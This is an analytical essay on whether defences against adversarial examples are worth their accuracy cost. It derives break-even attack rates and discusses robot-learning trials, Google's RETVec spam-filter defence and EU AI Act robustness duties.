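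### When an attack does more harm than a mistake

The rates above treat all errors as equally harmful. On a photo-sharing site, an ordinary error might put a holiday picture in the wrong album, while a successful attack might let banned material through. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even rate becomes

q* = L / (L + k · r)

With k = 100, the CIFAR-10 rate is 5.9/(5.9 + 7,528), or about 0.08%. The defence would then be worthwhile if attackers altered just one input in a thousand.

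| Model | Equal costs | Attacked error costs 10 times as much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 0.78% | 0.078% | 0.0078% |
| ImageNet | 16.4% | 1.9% | 0.20% | 0.020% |

An organisation that roughly knows its attack rate can calculate how harmful a successful attack must be to justify a defence. If attackers alter one input in 10,000, the CIFAR-10 defence is worthwhile only if an error on an altered input does at least 780 times as much harm as an ordinary error. At one input in a million, the figure is about 78,000 times.

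Errors caused by an attack can also do less harm than ordinary ones. In a hospital, someone might alter a scan to support a false insurance claim, which costs money, while an ordinary error might mean a missed tumour. If an error caused by an attack did a tenth of the harm of an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 defence would prevent more harm than it caused only if attackers altered more than 44% of the images.

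Whether an accuracy loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. For a defence with 75.28% robust accuracy, the ten-point loss that Bunzel thought might be too much breaks even at an attack rate of 0.13% if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error (k = 100). If the two are equally harmful, the two-point loss he found more acceptable breaks even at 2.6%, a rate many systems probably never reach.

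### What the formula leaves out

The share of traffic that comes from attackers depends on what the operator does. A good defence may deter them, and an operator who then measured a low attack rate might conclude that the defence was unnecessary. The formula should use the attack rate the operator would expect without the defence, which is harder to know.

Attackers can also keep trying. Against the CIFAR-10 model, an attacker who tries five different images has about a 76% chance of at least one success, if the results are independent. Someone running a spam campaign or trying to upload a banned picture can usually make five attempts.

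Many real attacks will fall outside the perturbation budget. If only a fifth of attacks stay within it and the defence does nothing against the rest, the gain falls from 75.28 points to about 15. The break-even attack rate then rises from 7.3% to 28%, if errors on clean and attacked inputs count equally.

Computation and delay also belong in the calculation. If they do as much harm per 100 inputs as m ordinary errors, and L and r are in percentage points, the rate becomes

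q* = (L + m) / (L + k · r)

For adversarial training, m is close to zero in a busy system, because the operator can spread the extra training over every later input. A slow purifier can have a larger m, because it delays every image. If the delay over 100 images annoyed users as much as one wrong answer, m would be 1, and a purifier with the CIFAR-10 model's accuracies would break even at 8.5% instead of 7.3%.

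### Trials with robots

A robot makes many decisions in sequence, and one bad decision can ruin the whole task. The accuracy gap may therefore be a poor measure of how much a defence harms the robot's performance.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognises hand gestures from a camera that tell the robot to start or stop following. Another steers the robot using a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby objects.

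They trained the gesture network against changes of one or two steps in each colour value. For the steering network, they used interval bounds to guarantee that the robot would not drive forward when the scanner showed an obstacle within 20 centimetres. The guarantee had three levels. Level 1 applied only when at least three neighbouring laser readings showed the obstacle, while at levels 2 and 3 a single reading was enough. Level 3 also covered a wider range of values for the other readings.

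| Network | Training | Accuracy on ordinary validation data (%) | Result in seven test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Standard | 98.4 | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Budget 1/255 | 92.8 | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Budget 2/255 | 71.9 | 18 misread gestures |
| Steering | Standard | 84.7 | 7 scenarios completed |
| Steering | Level 1 | 76.8 | 5 completed |
| Steering | Level 2 | 73.4 | 4 completed |
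| Steering | Level 3 | 53.2 | 0 completed |

A 5.6-point loss did not change the number of misread gestures, but a 7.9-point loss in steering accuracy left the robot unable to get around some boxes or along a narrow hallway. The level 1 and level 2 networks made all their steering errors while the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those where the guarantee ruled out forward movement.

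Nobody attacked the robot in these scenarios, so they show only how much the defence harms normal performance. It could still be useful, since an attack on the standard steering network could make it drive the robot forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Suppose, generously, that the standard robot fails whenever someone attacks it and the level 1 robot still completes five scenarios in seven. The defence then loses two sevenths of the runs without an attack and saves five sevenths of the runs with one, so it breaks even if attackers interfere with 29% of runs. If a collision were 100 times as bad as getting stuck, it would break even at 0.4%. The level 3 robot completed no scenarios, so it could never be worthwhile.

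In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer techniques changed the earlier result. They trained 456 models for simulated driving, gesture recognition and laser-guided steering. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs during training.

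According to the abstract, the lost accuracy "still outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude". The results don't support this if "robustness" means robust accuracy. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 lowered one gesture network's ordinary accuracy by 24.9 points, from 93.5% to 68.6%, but raised its robust accuracy by 74.7 points, from 2.3% to 77.0%. The body of the paper compares the accuracy lost to adversarial training only with the single-digit improvements from newer techniques, which were about a tenth as large.

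The break-even formula applies directly to the gesture results. Since the standard networks classified some attacked images correctly, the gain is the difference between the two robust accuracies. The last column compares each network with ViT-Small, the most accurate standard network, and weights all errors equally.

| Gesture network and training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Break-even attack rate |
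|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, standard | 94.1 | 0.8 | n/a |
| ResNet50, budget 1/255 | 86.1 | 18.9 | 31% |
| ResNet50, budget 4/255 | 68.6 | 77.0 | 25% |
| ViT-Small, budget 4/255 | 75.2 | 72.3 | 21% |
| ViT-Small, budget 4/255 with AWP | 85.5 | 58.3 | 13% |
| ViT-Large, budget 8/255 with AWP | 88.9 | 89.7 | 5.5% |

The last network is three points more accurate than a ViT-Large with standard training, though differences of this size could be due to chance. These break-even rates are probably too low, because the attack was fairly simple and a stronger one would cause more errors. Lechner and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on 459 newly collected images but robust accuracy on a validation set from the original collection, so a network can appear to do better under attack than without one.

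The driving results were much worse. Each combination of network and budget was scored on how often the car left the road in 400 simulations. Half the runs used summer and winter scenes like those in the training data, and most of the standard networks completed all 200 without a crash. No network adversarially trained at the larger budgets could drive safely. The other half used autumn or night scenes, which were missing from the training data. Adversarial training made every network worse in these conditions, especially in autumn.

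For laser-guided steering, the largest network had 85.2% accuracy with standard training and 78.7% with the level 1 guarantee. The earlier trials suggested that a working robot needs 80% accuracy, and none of the networks with a guarantee reached that.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that adversarial training isn't yet worth the loss of accuracy for robots. That is right for a robot nobody attacks. It is probably also right for the driving task however often attacks happen, because a car that can't stay on the road is useless even if it is robust. For gesture recognition, the answer depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, which the trials didn't measure.

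### Reducing the loss

The most direct way to make a defence more worthwhile is to reduce the accuracy it loses. Compared again with the best standard models, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer lowers the break-even rate on CIFAR-10 from 7.3% to 4.8%, and the billion-parameter network from Wang, Li and colleagues lowers it on ImageNet from 16.4% to 9.1%. Users get fewer wrong answers, but the developer pays for much more training.

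MixedNUTS, the mixture of a robust and a standard network, has the smallest loss of any model in VanillaBench's main CIFAR-10 track, at 4.27 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowers the break-even rate of its robust network from about 33% to 24%. However, the operator has to run extra computation on every input.

### Defending only some inputs

Attacks are rarely spread evenly across inputs. Suppose a company classifies a million images, 900,000 from its own cameras and 100,000 from strangers. Attackers alter 10,000 of the strangers' images. The overall attack rate is 1%, well below the CIFAR-10 model's break-even rate. Using the defended model on every image would correct the classification of about 7,500 attacked images but add about 58,400 errors on unaltered ones.

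If the company used the defence only for the strangers' images, it would still correct the same 7,500 but add only about 5,300 ordinary errors. That would make the defence worthwhile without any technical improvement. But honest strangers would then get worse answers than the company does. Anthropic's vetted access has a similar effect on users without approval. Separating the images this way works only while attackers can't get their inputs into the trusted group.

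When the source of an input tells the operator nothing, a cheap first stage can choose which inputs to defend. Suppose it sends a share a of ordinary inputs and a share d of attacked ones to the defended model, and the standard model handles the rest. If the defended model does as well on these inputs as on others, the break-even rate is

q* = a · L / (a · L + d · r)

A first stage that flags 5% of ordinary images and 60% of attacked ones would lower the break-even attack rate on CIFAR-10 from 7.3% to 0.65%. But it would leave 40% of attacked images undefended, so at attack rates above about 16% the operator would do better to defend every image. If the first stage flagged 5% of both kinds of image, it would be no better than choosing at random, and the break-even rate would return to 7.3%.

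An attacker who can study the first stage will try to lower d. A first stage can also save computation, as in Anthropic's cascade. This saving lowers the operator's costs without obviously shifting them to anyone else.

### A defence that improved the spam filter

Some defences improve the product even when nobody attacks it. Spammers misspell words, replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and insert invisible characters. Most text classifiers split text into pieces from a fixed list, and these tricks produce combinations of pieces that are rare in the classifier's training data.

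RETVec, developed at Google (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reads each word character by character. It turns each character into a 24-digit binary number, takes up to 16 characters per word, and uses a small network to compress the resulting 384 digits into 256 numbers. Training pulls the numbers for a word and its misspelt versions close together, so the classifier receives nearly the same input for both.

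On a news classification task, a small transformer using SentencePiece, a common way of splitting text, had 89.8% accuracy on clean text and 25.8% under three existing attacks that alter characters. With RETVec instead, it had 93.7% and 51.7%. Because RETVec also improved clean accuracy, it would be worth using here even if there were no attacks. But in other tests it reduced clean performance slightly. A convolutional network's clean accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell from 86.5% to 85.9%, and a larger pretrained language model lost half a point on a standard set of language tests.

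Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false alarm rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialised processors by 83%. Bursztein and colleagues explain that the 38% is the reduction in missed spam. With false alarms held at 0.80%, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points. The old model must therefore have missed about 1.34% of spam and the new one about 0.83%, so about 5,100 fewer spam emails in every million would get through.

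Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports a smaller reduction in missed spam, nearly 18%. Both figures could be correct, because holding false alarms constant puts the whole improvement into catching more spam, while a different threshold could split it between fewer misses and fewer false alarms. All of these measurements come from Google and were not independently checked.

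RETVec also helps with ordinary email, because honest people make typing errors too. Bursztein and colleagues cite estimates that 16% to 19% of search queries contain typos. RETVec needs no large table of word pieces, which saves memory and let Google use a smaller classifier. No group of users gets worse service as a result. Defences against tiny pixel changes are less likely to help with ordinary images, because cameras don't produce changes aimed at fooling a particular network.

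### Legal duties

The break-even rate depends on whose losses are counted. If an attacker fools a hiring system or a medical device, most of the harm may fall on applicants or patients, while the company that chose the model bears the drawbacks of defending it. The company's value of k could then be far lower than society's. A legal duty can narrow that difference by holding the company responsible for an inadequate defence, though the defence would reduce accuracy just as much.

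In a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev states that an AI system can't maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at once, and that organisations have to accept trade-offs and set priorities to suit the system, its use and the business. This is sensible advice for someone choosing between existing models, although larger networks and more training data have raised accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial inputs over the years. The advice doesn't cover how much accuracy an organisation should give up, or whose losses it should count.

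The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples. A company could probably argue that a defence that greatly reduces accuracy is inappropriate where attacks are unlikely, so the law leaves room for the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks. It also allows backup and fail-safe plans as ways of achieving robustness, so it doesn't prescribe adversarial training.

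The article could even discourage robust models, because providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use but have no matching duty to declare robust accuracy. A customer comparing two products would see how much accuracy a defence lost, but might not see how much robustness it added. The article does tell the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring both, which could eventually correct this. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine learning research, so that technical standards can make the duties more precise.

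The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until those dates, Article 15 will not require a company to add a defence if its own losses from attacks are too small to justify one.
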